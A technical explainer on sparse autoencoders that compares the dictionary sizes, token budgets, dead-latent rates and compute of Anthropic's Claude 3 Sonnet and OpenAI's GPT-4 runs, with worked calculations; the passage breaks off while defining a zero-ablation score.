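# Token budgets and dictionary sizes in published large sparse autoencoder training runs

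## What is counted: tokens, latents and training sites

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers use to break a language model's internal state into parts people can interpret. It contains a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each internal state as a sum of a few of them. Many of the directions match something recognisable. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), for example, describes directions for Arabic script and for DNA sequences. Research groups have since trained large dictionaries on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, and Meta's Llama 3.1. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) describes a dictionary of 16 million directions for GPT-4, trained on 40 billion tokens, which are the words and word fragments a language model splits text into.

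Dictionary size and the amount of training data largely determine how much compute a sparse autoencoder training run takes. Not every group has disclosed how much data it used, and those that have do not always count it the same way, so the terms have to be used carefully.

### Activations and training sites

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. This running list is called the residual stream, and each layer takes its input from it and adds its result back in. The two main parts of a layer are attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which then processes each token separately. The numbers the model computes for one token at any one place form a vector called the activation. Its length, d, depends on the model's design and on the place.

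A training site is the layer and component from which researchers take activations. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) uses three sites in each layer of Gemma 2: the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream after the MLP. The 9-billion-parameter version has 42 layers, so it has 126 sites. Each token of text gives one training vector at each site, so the same text can be used to train dictionaries at all 126 sites, but each dictionary is trained only on vectors from its own site.

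The training site also affects how accurately a dictionary must reconstruct activations. The residual stream carries everything that earlier layers pass to later ones, while a single attention or MLP output is usually a small fraction of it. Lieberum and colleagues point out that a modest error in reconstructing the stream can therefore hurt the model's predictions more than a relatively large error in one component's output.

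### The autoencoder and its loss

The encoder multiplies an activation x by a matrix E with n rows and d columns, adds a bias, and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero. This gives a list z of n numbers, one for each latent. The decoder multiplies z by a second matrix D, with d rows and n columns, and adds another bias to give the rebuilt activation x̂:

z = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

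Each column of D is the direction that belongs to one latent. Training adjusts the matrices and biases to reduce a loss, which in most designs has the form

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(z)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, weighted by λ, penalises activity among the latents. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports that, for a given method and dictionary size, greater sparsity typically means a worse reconstruction. To compare errors between models, Gao and colleagues divide the mean squared error by the error of always predicting the average activation. A score of 0 is perfect, and a score of 1 is no better than always predicting the average.

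In a small example, each activation has two numbers and the dictionary has three latents, with directions 120° apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Both matrices use these directions, the biases are zero, and σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If the activation is (2, 0), the encoder's products are 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU changes these to 2, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns (2, 0), so the error is zero with one latent active.

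If the activation is twice the first direction plus once the second, it is about (1.5, 0.87). Its products with the three directions are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so only the first latent is active, at 1.5. The decoder returns (1.5, 0), for a squared error of 0.75. This reconstruction omits the second direction and gives the first a coefficient of 1.5 instead of 2. If all three directions are present in equal amounts, they cancel to (0, 0), and no decoder could distinguish them from an empty input.

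### Why the dictionary is larger than the activation

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use this three-direction arrangement to illustrate superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. This works if the features seldom occur together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in small ReLU networks but warned that it was very unclear how much carries over to real networks. If large language models also use superposition, a dictionary with only d directions is too small to list the features their activations contain. Bricken and colleagues therefore looked for more directions than there were neurons, and later groups have done the same.

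Nobody knows how many features a trained model has, so the people who train a dictionary choose its size. A good score does not prove that the dictionary has found the model's own features. Shi and colleagues describe control experiments in which researchers froze part of an autoencoder at its random starting values, or held the directions close to them, and trained the rest. These controls scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained dictionaries. This is one reason to follow Lieberum and colleagues, who call a learned unit a "latent" and keep "feature" for the concept the model is supposed to represent.

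### Three ways to enforce sparsity

An L1 penalty adds λ times the sum of the latent values to the loss, so training pushes weak values towards zero. TopK keeps the k largest values on each token and zeroes the rest. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, zeroes anything below it, and adds a penalty for each latent that remains active.

Bricken and colleagues used L1, which shrinks useful values along with useless ones. In the example above, with λ = 0.1, the loss for the first activation is (2 − a)² + 0.1a, where a is the value of the first latent. This loss is smallest at a = 1.95, below the true value of 2. TopK and JumpReLU avoid this shrinkage because neither penalises the size of a value. TopK allows every token the same number of latents, while JumpReLU lets the number vary from token to token.

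### Counting latents

Dictionary size, or width, is the total number of latents, n. The expansion factor is n divided by d. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, which is k under TopK.

Bricken and colleagues (2023) trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer, using just over 8 billion activations. Most of their detailed analysis concerned a dictionary of 4,096 latents.

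Those runs had expansion factors of 1 to 256. The same model's residual stream has 128 dimensions, so a dictionary of 131,072 latents there would have had an expansion factor of 1,024. Expansion factors from different sites therefore do not reliably show which dictionary is larger.

The nominal size can also overstate how many latents are in use, because some stop activating during training. These dead latents still take up memory but contribute nothing to the reconstruction. In the February issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Templeton, Batson and Henighan attribute a closely related problem, many latents that almost never activate, to the L1 penalty, which they say kills latents before they find a useful direction. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens. Bricken and colleagues checked for latents that had not activated over 12,500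 training steps of 8,192 activations each, or about 102 million activations, so a latent could be dead by Gao and colleagues' later definition but not by theirs.

### Counting tokens

The token budget, T, is the number of training steps multiplied by the batch size, which is the number of activations in each step. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues ran 1 million steps with batches of 8,192, so T was 8.19 billion. Anthropic's April 2024 *Circuits Updates* gave 200,000 steps as a reasonable default, with batches of 2,048 or 4,096. T is then 0.41 or 0.82 billion, a twentieth or a tenth of the 2023 figure.

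A token budget can be larger or smaller than the amount of text it came from. Bricken and colleagues ran their model on 40 million passages and kept the activations of 250 tokens from each. They used about four-fifths of the resulting 10 billion. Lieberum and colleagues discarded the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text or serve as padding.

When a run repeats data, multiplying its steps by its batch size gives a larger number than the count of distinct activations. For one set of comparison runs on the small model GPT-2, Gao and colleagues made eight passes over 6.4 billion tokens, which gives a budget of 51.2 billion. Bricken and colleagues found it important not to repeat data.

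### What training costs

Each of the two matrices contains d·n numbers, so an autoencoder has about 2·d·n parameters; the biases are negligible. In an example from Bricken and colleagues, a hundredfold expansion of a layer 10,000 wide has a million latents and about 20 billion parameters, as many as a sizeable language model.

For every token, the forward pass multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the product to a sum, which is two operations. The backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters, takes about twice as many. The resulting rule of six operations per parameter per token comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), where it applies to transformers. For a sparse autoencoder it gives

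C ≈ 6 × 2·d·n × T = 12·d·n·T

The largest of the 2023 dictionaries, with d = 512, n = 131,072 and T = 8.19 billion, needed about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, a figure derived from an approximate formula. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives an itemised count that totals about 13·d·n for each combined forward and backward pass. This is close enough to the formula for comparing runs that differ by factors of ten or more.

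The factor of 12 assumes dense arithmetic, in which the computer carries out every multiplication, including those by zero. A dense training step contains six matrix products of about 2·d·n operations per token:

- the forward products of the encoder and the decoder
- the gradients for the decoder weights, the latent values, the encoder weights and the bias that the encoder subtracts from its input

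Only the encoder's forward product has to be dense, since it determines which latents are active. The other five products involve lists that are almost entirely zeros. Gao and colleagues wrote code to exploit this, which could in theory reduce the computation by a factor of up to six, to about 2·d·n·T. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the number of multiplications per token as d·n for a TopK encoder and d·k for a sparse decoder. With 32 of 131,072 latents active, the decoder accounts for about 0.02% of the multiplications in the forward pass.

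Skipping zeros changes the constant factor, but compute still scales with n·T, because each of the T tokens must be multiplied by all n rows of the encoder. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) gives the same scaling for a single dense training step, with compute proportional to batch size times activation length times number of latents. In Anthropic's April issue, Lindsey and colleagues likewise treat compute as proportional to the number of latents times the number of steps when other settings stay fixed.

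A group with a fixed compute budget therefore cannot choose n and T independently. Doubling the dictionary size halves the number of tokens it can train on. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) describes the same trade-off between parameters and training tokens in language models.

The formula leaves out the compute needed to run the language model and produce the activations. By the same rule, this takes about two operations per language model parameter for each token. It grows with T but not with n, so extra tokens require somewhat more compute than extra latents. Less of this compute is needed per dictionary when many dictionaries share one set of stored activations, as those of Lieberum and colleagues did.

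### Tokens per latent and activations per latent

Tokens per latent, T/n, is the simplest way to compare runs of different sizes. The encoder evaluates every latent on every token, so T/n is not the number of tokens each latent sees. The table gives T/n for three ways of using the 6.6 × 10¹⁸ operations of the largest 2023 run. Bricken and colleagues trained only the dictionary in the middle row; the other two rows are calculated.

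| Latents (n) | Tokens (T) | Tokens per latent (T/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 65.5 billion | 4,000,000 |
| 131,072 | 8.19 billion | 62,500 |
| 1,048,576 | 1.02 billion | 977 |

If two training runs use the same compute but one has a dictionary eight times larger, their ratios of tokens to latents differ by a factor of 64, because the run with the larger dictionary trains on one-eighth as many tokens.

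The expected number of activations per latent is a closer measure than T/n of how much data each latent gets, because the reconstruction error adjusts a latent's direction only on tokens where that latent is active. Each token activates L0 latents on average, so the whole run contains L0·T activations, and the average latent receives L0·T/n of them.

Runs with the same number of tokens per latent can differ widely in how often their latents are active. Anthropic's April issue lists nine runs on small models, each with 131,072 latents, 200,000 steps and a batch size of 4,096, which gives 6,250 tokens per latent. Their L0 ranged from 8.7, for a residual stream under a strong penalty, to 264, for an MLP under a weak one. Multiplying tokens per latent by L0 gives about 54,000 activations for the average latent in the first case and 1.65 million in the second.

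Even this is an average over latents that activate at very different rates. In the 2023 dictionaries, latents were typically active on between one in a thousand and one in a million tokens. Over 8.19 billion tokens, that means 8.2 million activations at the common end and about 8,200 at the rare end, so a latent at the rare end needs a thousand times as much text to collect the same number of examples. Bricken and colleagues kept finding rarer latents as they enlarged the dictionary.

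## Claude 3 Sonnet: up to 34 million latents, token count undisclosed

Bricken and colleagues (2023) studied a model with a single layer, and it was unclear whether their method would work on a much larger one. Eight months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They studied the finetuned version that customers used, not the base model.

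*Scaling Monosemanticity* describes three dictionaries trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents, which it calls 1M, 4M and 34M. It covers their contents in detail but does not give the number of training tokens.

### The training site

All three dictionaries use the residual stream halfway through the model, partly because this takes less compute. The residual stream has fewer dimensions than the MLP layer, so a dictionary with the same number of latents has smaller matrices. In the one-layer model of 2023, for instance, a dictionary trained on the residual stream would have needed a quarter as much compute as one trained on the MLP layer.

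Templeton and colleagues also wanted to reduce cross-layer superposition. A model may compute a feature partly in one layer and partly in another, so a dictionary trained on one layer's MLP gets only a piece of it. The residual stream combines the pieces from earlier layers. This doesn't help with features that later layers complete, and they regard the problem as unsolved.

Anthropic's researchers picked the middle of the model because they expected to find abstract features there. This worked well for some prompts. For others, when they traced how Sonnet arrived at its answer, the important latents represented little more than the input or the output. They suspect that in those cases most of the relevant computation happened before or after the middle layer.

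### Method and training data

The autoencoder uses a ReLU and an L1 penalty, as in 2023. Bricken and colleagues fixed every decoder direction at length one, whereas Templeton and colleagues let the length vary and multiply each latent's value by it in the penalty. Without that factor, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving a latent's value and doubling the length of its direction. In its April 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic called this probably the most important change since the 2023 work.

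The penalty weight λ was 5. The researchers first rescaled the activations so that their average squared length equalled the number of dimensions, which is meant to make λ comparable across models of different sizes.

The training text resembled parts of Sonnet's pretraining data, but it contained no images and no conversations in the format Sonnet uses as an assistant. Some latents still responded to such material. For example, one that is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge was also active on pictures of it. When the researchers held this latent at ten times its maximum value, Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge.

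### Reconstruction and dead latents

In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents were active on the average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance, which means a normalized error of at most 0.35. Anthropic had reported an error of 0.16 and 33 active latents for a dictionary trained with the same λ on the residual stream of a four-layer model. The comparison is rough because the Sonnet figures are only bounds, but it suggests that Sonnet's activations were harder to reconstruct.

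At the end of training, the researchers counted a latent as dead if it was not active in a sample of 10 million tokens. They reported the percentages in the table below. The other two columns are derived by arithmetic.

| Dictionary size | Dead latents (reported) | Dead latents (calculated) | Living latents (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | 0.02 million | 1.03 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 1.47 million | 2.73 million |
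| 33,554,432 | 65% | 21.8 million | 11.7 million |

The 34M dictionary is eight times the size of the 4M dictionary but has only 4.3 times as many living latents. Its dead latents outnumber all the latents in the 4M dictionary five to one. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024), published a month after the paper, reported "tens of millions" of features in Sonnet. This fits the nominal size of the largest dictionary, but not its roughly 12 million living latents.

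If the code used dense arithmetic, dead latents were also taking up about 65% of the compute used for the 34M dictionary by the end of training. The share over the whole run could be lower, since "Scaling Monosemanticity" does not report when the latents died.

The count of 21.8 million dead latents may include a few that were merely very rare. A latent that activates on average once per 10 million tokens has about a 37% chance of not activating in a random sample of that size. Such latents could not plausibly account for most of the count, and Templeton and colleagues expected better training procedures to reduce it. OpenAI's researchers, working on GPT-4 at about the same time, added a loss term to keep latents alive.

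### What Anthropic withheld

Sonnet is a proprietary model, and Templeton and colleagues cite safety and competition as reasons for withholding details. They do not report the model's size, the length of the activation vector, the number of training steps or the compute budget, and they left the units off certain plots.

The number of dimensions in Sonnet's residual stream, d, is not public, so the expansion factor and the number of parameters are unknown. The 34M dictionary has about 67 billion parameters for every thousand of these dimensions. The compute estimate of 12·d·n·T has two unknowns, d and the token count T.

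*Scaling Monosemanticity* reports training for one epoch, a single pass through the data, so the token budget equals the number of distinct activations. It used a scaling analysis to choose the number of steps for the 34M dictionary that would give the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute. Calculating a token count from this would require the compute budget and the constants of the fitted curves, and the paper gives neither. It also does not explain how the step counts for the two smaller dictionaries were set.

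### Why the April 2024 defaults do not fill the gap

Templeton and colleagues refer readers to the April 2024 *Circuits Updates* for details of their method. The defaults there come to 0.41 or 0.82 billion tokens, depending on the batch size, but there are several problems with using either total as the Sonnet figure.

Anthropic offered 200,000 steps only as a reasonable starting point and wrote that it varied the number according to scaling laws, as it did for the 34M dictionary. Even if that run kept the April batch size, which Anthropic does not confirm, the number of steps would still be unknown.

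The published April results also come from much smaller runs, on models with one and four layers. The 34M dictionary is 256 times the size of the dictionaries trained in those runs. A budget of 6,250 tokens per latent for those dictionaries would be only 24 per latent for the 34M dictionary. Anthropic mentioned training dictionaries with up to "single digit millions" of latents without issues, but 34 million is well beyond that.

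The rates of dead latents support the same conclusion. In April, Anthropic reported that fewer than 1% of its latents were dead at the end of training, so it used no special technique to revive them. The 1M Sonnet dictionary came close, at 2%, but the larger Sonnet dictionaries had rates of 35% and 65%, so the April result did not hold for them. Anthropic has not published enough to tell whether the model, the dictionary size or the length of training caused the difference.

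The engineering post also describes shuffling 100 billion training data points of one kilobyte each, or 100 terabytes in total, but it dates this to the work on *Towards Monosemanticity*, not Sonnet. The size of each point fits, since the one-layer model's MLP layer has 512 activations, which would take up 1,024 bytes at two bytes each. *Towards Monosemanticity* describes only 10 billion activations, a tenth of the post's figure, and Anthropic does not explain the difference. The post also mentions a set of 100 million tokens, which Anthropic used to find example texts for each latent, not for training.

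### Later updates

Anthropic's researchers posted the Sonnet paper on arXiv in May 2026, two years after its first publication. The new version gives the same dictionary sizes, training site and rates of dead latents, and omits the same details.

In June 2024, within weeks of the Sonnet paper, Anthropic compared the L1 method with TopK and with Gated autoencoders, which determine whether a latent is active separately from how strong it is. Both newer designs did significantly better, although Anthropic had spent less effort tuning them. This was evidence that the same data could have produced better dictionaries.

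By January 2025, Anthropic had changed most of its default settings:

| Setting | April 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function | ReLU | JumpReLU |
| Sparsity penalty | L1 | tanh, which levels off for large values |
| Default λ | 5 | 20 |
| Increase of λ from zero | over the first 5% of training | over the whole run |
| Default learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.0002 |
| Batch size | 2,048 or 4,096 | 32,768 |
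| Training steps | 200,000 by default, varied by scaling laws | set by scaling laws, no default given |

The two values of λ are not comparable, because they multiply different penalties.

The January settings also include two measures against dead latents. The first is a small extra penalty on latents that stay below their threshold, which lets training adjust a latent even when it is inactive. Anthropic describes this penalty as extremely helpful. The second is to set the encoder's initial biases so that about 10,000 latents are active on each token at the start, whatever the dictionary size, and every latent begins with some activity.

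With the larger batch, 200,000 steps would use 6.6 billion tokens, eight times the upper April figure, so a guess about the token budget depends heavily on which set of defaults one picks. Anthropic does not claim to have trained any dictionary for that long.

The closest thing to a disclosure is *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., March 2025), which gives token counts for cross-layer transcoders trained on a later Anthropic model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input. In the cross-layer version, each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million latents across all layers and was trained on about 16 billion tokens, or 533 per latent. The largest for a smaller, 18-layer research model had 10 million latents and was trained on about 3 billion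 tokens, or 300 per latent.

Ameisen and colleagues increased the number of training steps slightly more slowly than the number of latents, a rule they call a rough best guess. None of this gives the Sonnet figure, because the model, method and training data all differed. At 533 tokens per latent, the 34M dictionary would have used 18 billion tokens, over 40 times the lower April figure. Because these guesses are so far apart, the Sonnet token budget is best left blank in any comparison.

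### Which concepts get their own latent

The Sonnet paper is more useful on how large a dictionary must be to contain a latent for a given concept. Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in the 34M dictionary. They wanted to know what determines whether a dictionary includes a concept.

To test a concept, "Scaling Monosemanticity" gave Sonnet a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and recorded the five latents most active on the last token. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of each latent from the text that activates it, and a person judged whether any explanation singled out the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing the latent responds to. An explanation like "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would fail, but one that ended "especially Richard Feynman" would just pass.

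The researchers applied this to four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and foods (fruits and vegetables). Each category had 100 to 200 concepts. They chose concepts with one-word names that have few other common meanings, and included some that are common in text and some that are rare.

They measured frequency by searching for the name, with a space on either side, in a text collection used as a proxy for the autoencoder's training data. This measure is crude because it counts every use of "lead" as a mention of the metal, for example, and misses a name followed by a comma or full stop.

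Elements that the text mentions often almost always had a latent, while those it mentions rarely or not at all had none. For each dictionary, the researchers plotted the share of concepts with a latent against the frequency of the concept. Larger dictionaries included rarer concepts, and the frequency a concept needed to have a latent was similar for all four categories.

A concept becomes more likely than not to have a latent when its frequency reaches roughly one divided by the number of living latents. Using the counts calculated above, that is about one mention in 1.03 million tokens for the 1M dictionary, one in 2.73 million for the 4M dictionary and one in 11.7 million for the 34M dictionary. The measured thresholds were consistently slightly lower, so each dictionary tended to have latents for concepts a little rarer than this rule predicts.

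When the researchers multiplied each concept's frequency, f, by the number of living latents in the dictionary, N, the three curves roughly coincided. The chance that a concept has its own latent therefore depends approximately on the product alone:

P(concept has a latent) ≈ S(log(f·N))

S follows an S-shaped curve from near 0 for rare concepts to near 1 for common ones, and reaches one half where f·N is slightly below 1. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion living latents.

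Dead latents don't count towards N, so they reduce what a dictionary covers. The 34M dictionary is 32 times the size of the 1M dictionary, but its threshold is only about 11 times lower. If none of its latents had died and the rule still held, it would have covered concepts about three times rarer than it did.

Templeton and colleagues speculate that the pattern may come from Zipf's law, under which the frequency of the nth most common word is approximately proportional to 1/n. If concepts also follow this law, and a dictionary learns them roughly in order of frequency, then a dictionary with ten times as many living latents reaches concepts that are ten times rarer.

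Concept frequency only partly explains what larger dictionaries add, because they also split concepts that smaller ones already have. The 1M dictionary has a single latent for San Francisco, the 4M dictionary has two, and the 34M dictionary has eleven more specific ones. Other additions are new, such as a group of earthquake latents in the two larger dictionaries that the researchers could not match to anything nearby in the smallest.

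The rule predicts which named concepts a dictionary will include, but not how often a latent has to be active, because a latent and the name of its concept can differ in frequency. With up to 300 latents active per token and 11.7 million alive, the average live latent in the 34M dictionary could be active as often as once in 39,000 tokens. A name at the threshold appears about 300 times less often than that. Part of this gap is expected, since latents also respond to descriptions and related topics, and very common latents raise the average.

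A dictionary that lacks a latent for a concept may still represent it through other latents. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a dictionary could represent by combining a latent for large cities that are not capitals with one for places in New York State.

### Whose training data matters

The autoencoder's training data closely resembled Sonnet's own, so a concept that was rare in one was usually rare in the other. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a latent was missing because the autoencoder was trained on too few examples or because Sonnet represented the concept only weakly. This matters when choosing a token budget, because more or better-chosen autoencoder data would fix only the first problem.

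A later experiment on Sonnet supports the first explanation. In September 2024, Anthropic reported that the 34M dictionary had few latents specific to biological weapons. Researchers added synthetic text on the topic to the autoencoder's training data without changing Sonnet. Before this, the most relevant latents concerned dangerous or illegal items in general. Afterwards, the most useful latent for recognising harmful biology prompts responded specifically to discussion of modifying pathogens. So Sonnet already represented the topic in more detail than the first dictionary had captured. The experiment covered only one topic, and Anthropic does not report how much text it added or how many latents it gained.

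*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports something similar for images. In a collection of bird photographs, very few birds have purple underparts. The autoencoder learned no dedicated latent for this trait, and the latent that matched it best retrieved four images without it. The paper attributes the failure to the trait's rarity, though a single trait is weak evidence.

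They also warn about tests of this kind. Scores for matching latents to concepts rose steadily with dictionary size even for an untrained autoencoder, because a larger dictionary offers more chances of an accidental match. The Sonnet experiment is less prone to this problem because it was limited to five latents per concept regardless of dictionary size, and a person checked the explanations.

### From living latents to training tokens

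Templeton and colleagues draw a conclusion about data from their result. Suppose an autoencoder must see a concept some fixed number of times, m, before it learns a latent for it. A dictionary with N living latents reaches concepts with a frequency of about 1/N, and such a concept appears about T/N times in T tokens. Setting T/N equal to m gives

T ≈ m·N

If the number of tokens needed grows in proportion to the number of latents learned, the 34M dictionary would have needed about 11 times as many tokens as the 1M dictionary.

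The published results cannot confirm this, because m depends on the undisclosed token counts. A concept at the threshold appears about 970 times per billion tokens for the 1M dictionary, 370 for the 4M and 85 for the 34M. If all three had trained on the same number of tokens, the largest would have learned its rarest concepts from about an eleventh as many examples as the smallest, so m would not be fixed. If the larger dictionaries trained on more tokens, some of their better coverage may come from the extra data rather than their size.

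## GPT-4: 16 million latents and 40 billion tokens

A few weeks after Anthropic published its Sonnet paper, OpenAI described a dictionary of similar scale and gave its token count. Gao and colleagues used the TopK method to train 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations, or 2,500 tokens per latent. GPT-4, like Sonnet, is proprietary, so many of the same details are missing.

### Settings

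| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary size | 16 million | reported |
| Token budget | 40 billion | reported |
| Training site | residual stream, five-sixths of the way through | reported |
| Context length | 64 tokens | reported |
| Sharding | 512-way | reported |
| Dead latents | 7% | reported |
| Batch size | 131,072 tokens | reported for most experiments |
| Training steps | about 305,000 | calculated, if that batch size applied |
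| Tokens per latent | about 2,400 | calculated |
| Living latents | about 15.6 million | calculated |
| Active latents per token (k) | unknown | not stated for this run |
| Activation length, expansion factor, compute | unknown | undisclosed |

The dictionary probably has 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, latents, because the sizes that OpenAI's researchers write out in full are powers of two. That gives 2,384 tokens per latent, compared with 2,500 for exactly 16 million latents.

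OpenAI's researchers chose large batches to spread the work over many processors. With batches of 4,096 tokens, the larger of Anthropic's April 2024 defaults, the run would have taken almost 10 million steps. In tests on GPT-2 small, batch size made little difference to dictionaries trained to convergence (until the loss stopped falling), but it mattered a lot when the aim was the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. The 16-million-latent run stopped before convergence, so its batch size may have affected the result.

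Gao and colleagues extrapolated the learning rate from smaller dictionaries. They wrote in an Alignment Forum discussion that they had worked out how to scale all the relevant settings before launching the large run.

OpenAI's researchers wanted a later layer than the middle one Anthropic had used in Sonnet, because they expected a layer near the end to contain many features without being specialised for predicting the next token. They published a comparison of layers only for GPT-2 small, where dictionaries for the last layer seemed worse than those for layer 8 of 12, and dictionaries for early layers needed noticeably more tokens to converge. If GPT-4 behaves the same way, a token budget that suits a late layer could be too small for an early one.

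The researchers took each activation just after layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before it enters the next component. They also scaled every activation to length one. Otherwise, tokens with unusually long activations would dominate the loss. At most layers of GPT-2 small, for example, the activation for the first token of a passage is more than ten times as long as the others.

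### Active latents and smaller dictionaries

Gao and colleagues do not state the value of k for the largest run. Their other GPT-4 dictionaries used 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 active latents per token. If k was in that range, the average latent in the 16-million-latent dictionary was active on between 76,000 and 1.2 million of the 40 billion training tokens.

There was also no agreed best value of k to assume. In the forum discussion, the researchers wrote that they did not know which k made latents most interpretable. On GPT-2 small, a larger k made latents harder to explain by simple token patterns, but up to a point it made single latents match known concepts better.

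"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" also reports GPT-4 dictionaries of about 128,000 and 1 million latents, used to compare latent quality at different sizes. The experiments that varied k used dictionaries on the order of 10,000 to 100,000 latents. The 40-billion-token figure applies only to the 16-million-latent dictionary.

### Keeping latents alive

TopK can easily leave latents unused, because a latent that never ranks among the top k gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss and is unlikely to become useful later.

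Gao and colleagues attribute most of their success in avoiding this to two measures. The first was to initialize the decoder with random directions of length one and the encoder as its transpose, so each latent initially read the same direction that it wrote. Training then adjusted the two matrices separately.

The arithmetic for a single latent shows why this helps. Suppose the latent reads direction u and has the value a = u·x, and leave out the biases. If it also writes direction u, the squared error of the reconstruction is

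‖x − a·u‖² = ‖x‖² − a²

so the latent reduces the error as soon as it is active. If it instead writes an unrelated direction v, also of length one, the error is

‖x − a·v‖² = ‖x‖² − 2a(v·x) + a²

For a random v, the middle term is zero on average, so the latent typically increases the reconstruction error by a² at first. Training has to correct this before the latent is useful.

The second measure is an auxiliary loss, called AuxK, which gives dead latents something to learn from:

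1. During training, the code flags dead latents, typically after 10 million tokens without activity, or about 76 steps with batches of 131,072.
2. The autoencoder rebuilds the activation as usual, which leaves an error e = x − x̂.
3. The code picks the dead latents with the largest values on that token, typically 512 of them, and decodes them to produce an estimate ê of the error.
4. It adds the squared error of this estimate to the loss, with a small weight α, typically 1/32.

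The full loss is then

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

The auxiliary loss trains dead latents to learn directions that the live latents don't capture. If a dead latent's activation becomes large enough to rank among the top k on some token, the latent rejoins the ordinary reconstruction. The auxiliary loss adds only about 10% to the compute because the encoder has already calculated a value for every latent. At large scale, the loss very occasionally produced an invalid number, and the researchers set it to zero in those cases to stop the run from collapsing.

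To test the measures, they trained dictionaries of about 2 million latents on GPT-2 small, with k = 32. Without either measure, up to 90% of the latents died. With one or both, the number of dead latents rose sharply early in training and then generally fell. Since the GPT-4 run ended early, its share of dead latents, 7%, might have fallen further. The 90% and 7% figures come from different models and dictionary sizes, so they do not show how many GPT-4 latents the measures kept alive.

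The GPT-4 dictionary has about half as many latents as Anthropic's largest Sonnet dictionary but about a third more living ones, because 65% of the Sonnet dictionary's latents were dead. The ReLU dictionaries that OpenAI trained for comparison had similar or lower rates of dead latents without TopK, helped by other measures such as periodically restarting dead latents.

A 10-million-token window may be too short for a dictionary this large. A latent active once in 15 million tokens on average has about an even chance of missing the whole window. It would then be counted as dead, and the auxiliary loss would pull it towards the remaining error, even if it already represented a rare concept correctly. The researchers describe one activation per 10 million tokens as "in some sense" the minimum frequency, but add that the small weight on the auxiliary loss may allow rarer latents to survive.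 A much larger dictionary, meant to cover rarer concepts, would probably need a longer window.

### Sparse kernels

To avoid most of the work in five of the six matrix products in a training step, OpenAI's researchers wrote kernels, which are low-level programs for graphics processors:

- For the decoder's forward pass, the kernel adds up the k decoder columns that belong to active latents and skips the rest.
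- For the two weight gradients, it calculates changes only for the encoder rows and decoder columns of active latents.
- For the gradient of the latent values, it calculates only the k entries that are not zero.
- For the bias that the encoder subtracts from its input, the code first sums the gradients over the whole batch and then multiplies by the encoder matrix once, instead of once per token.

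With k = 32 and 16.8 million latents, the decoder's forward pass needs about one multiplication for every 524,000 in the dense version. The other savings are similarly large, so the theoretical total saving approaches a factor of six. In practice, Gao and colleagues found that the encoder's forward pass accounted for much of the remaining compute. They do not give a measured speedup for the kernels alone, but report that a naive implementation could be ten times slower than their whole optimised system at the largest scales.

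The encoder's output also takes up a lot of memory. For one batch of 131,072 tokens, it consists of 2.2 trillion numbers, of which TopK keeps about 4.2 million if k is 32. The parameters take up memory too, with about 34 billion for every thousand dimensions of GPT-4's residual stream. The 512-way sharding divides the output and parameters among processors. If the latents were split equally, each shard held 32,768, the size of an entire dictionary in some of the group's smaller experiments. The shards then had to exchange their largest values at every step to find the k largest overall.

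OpenAI has not published the length of GPT-4's activations, so the compute for the run is unknown. By the formulas given earlier, the run would have taken about 8.1 × 10²¹ operations for every thousand activation dimensions with dense arithmetic, or 1.3 × 10²¹ with ideal sparse kernels. The researchers plot the compute for their scaling experiments only as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute, which OpenAI has not published either.

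### Two measures of what the reconstruction loses

To test how much of the relevant information a dictionary captures, researchers replace the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, run the later layers on them, and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. Gao and colleagues report the result for the 16-million-latent dictionary in two ways that give very different impressions.

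The zero-ablation score compares the damage with what happens when the activations are replaced by zeros:

score = (L_zero − L_rebuilt) / (L_zero − L_original)

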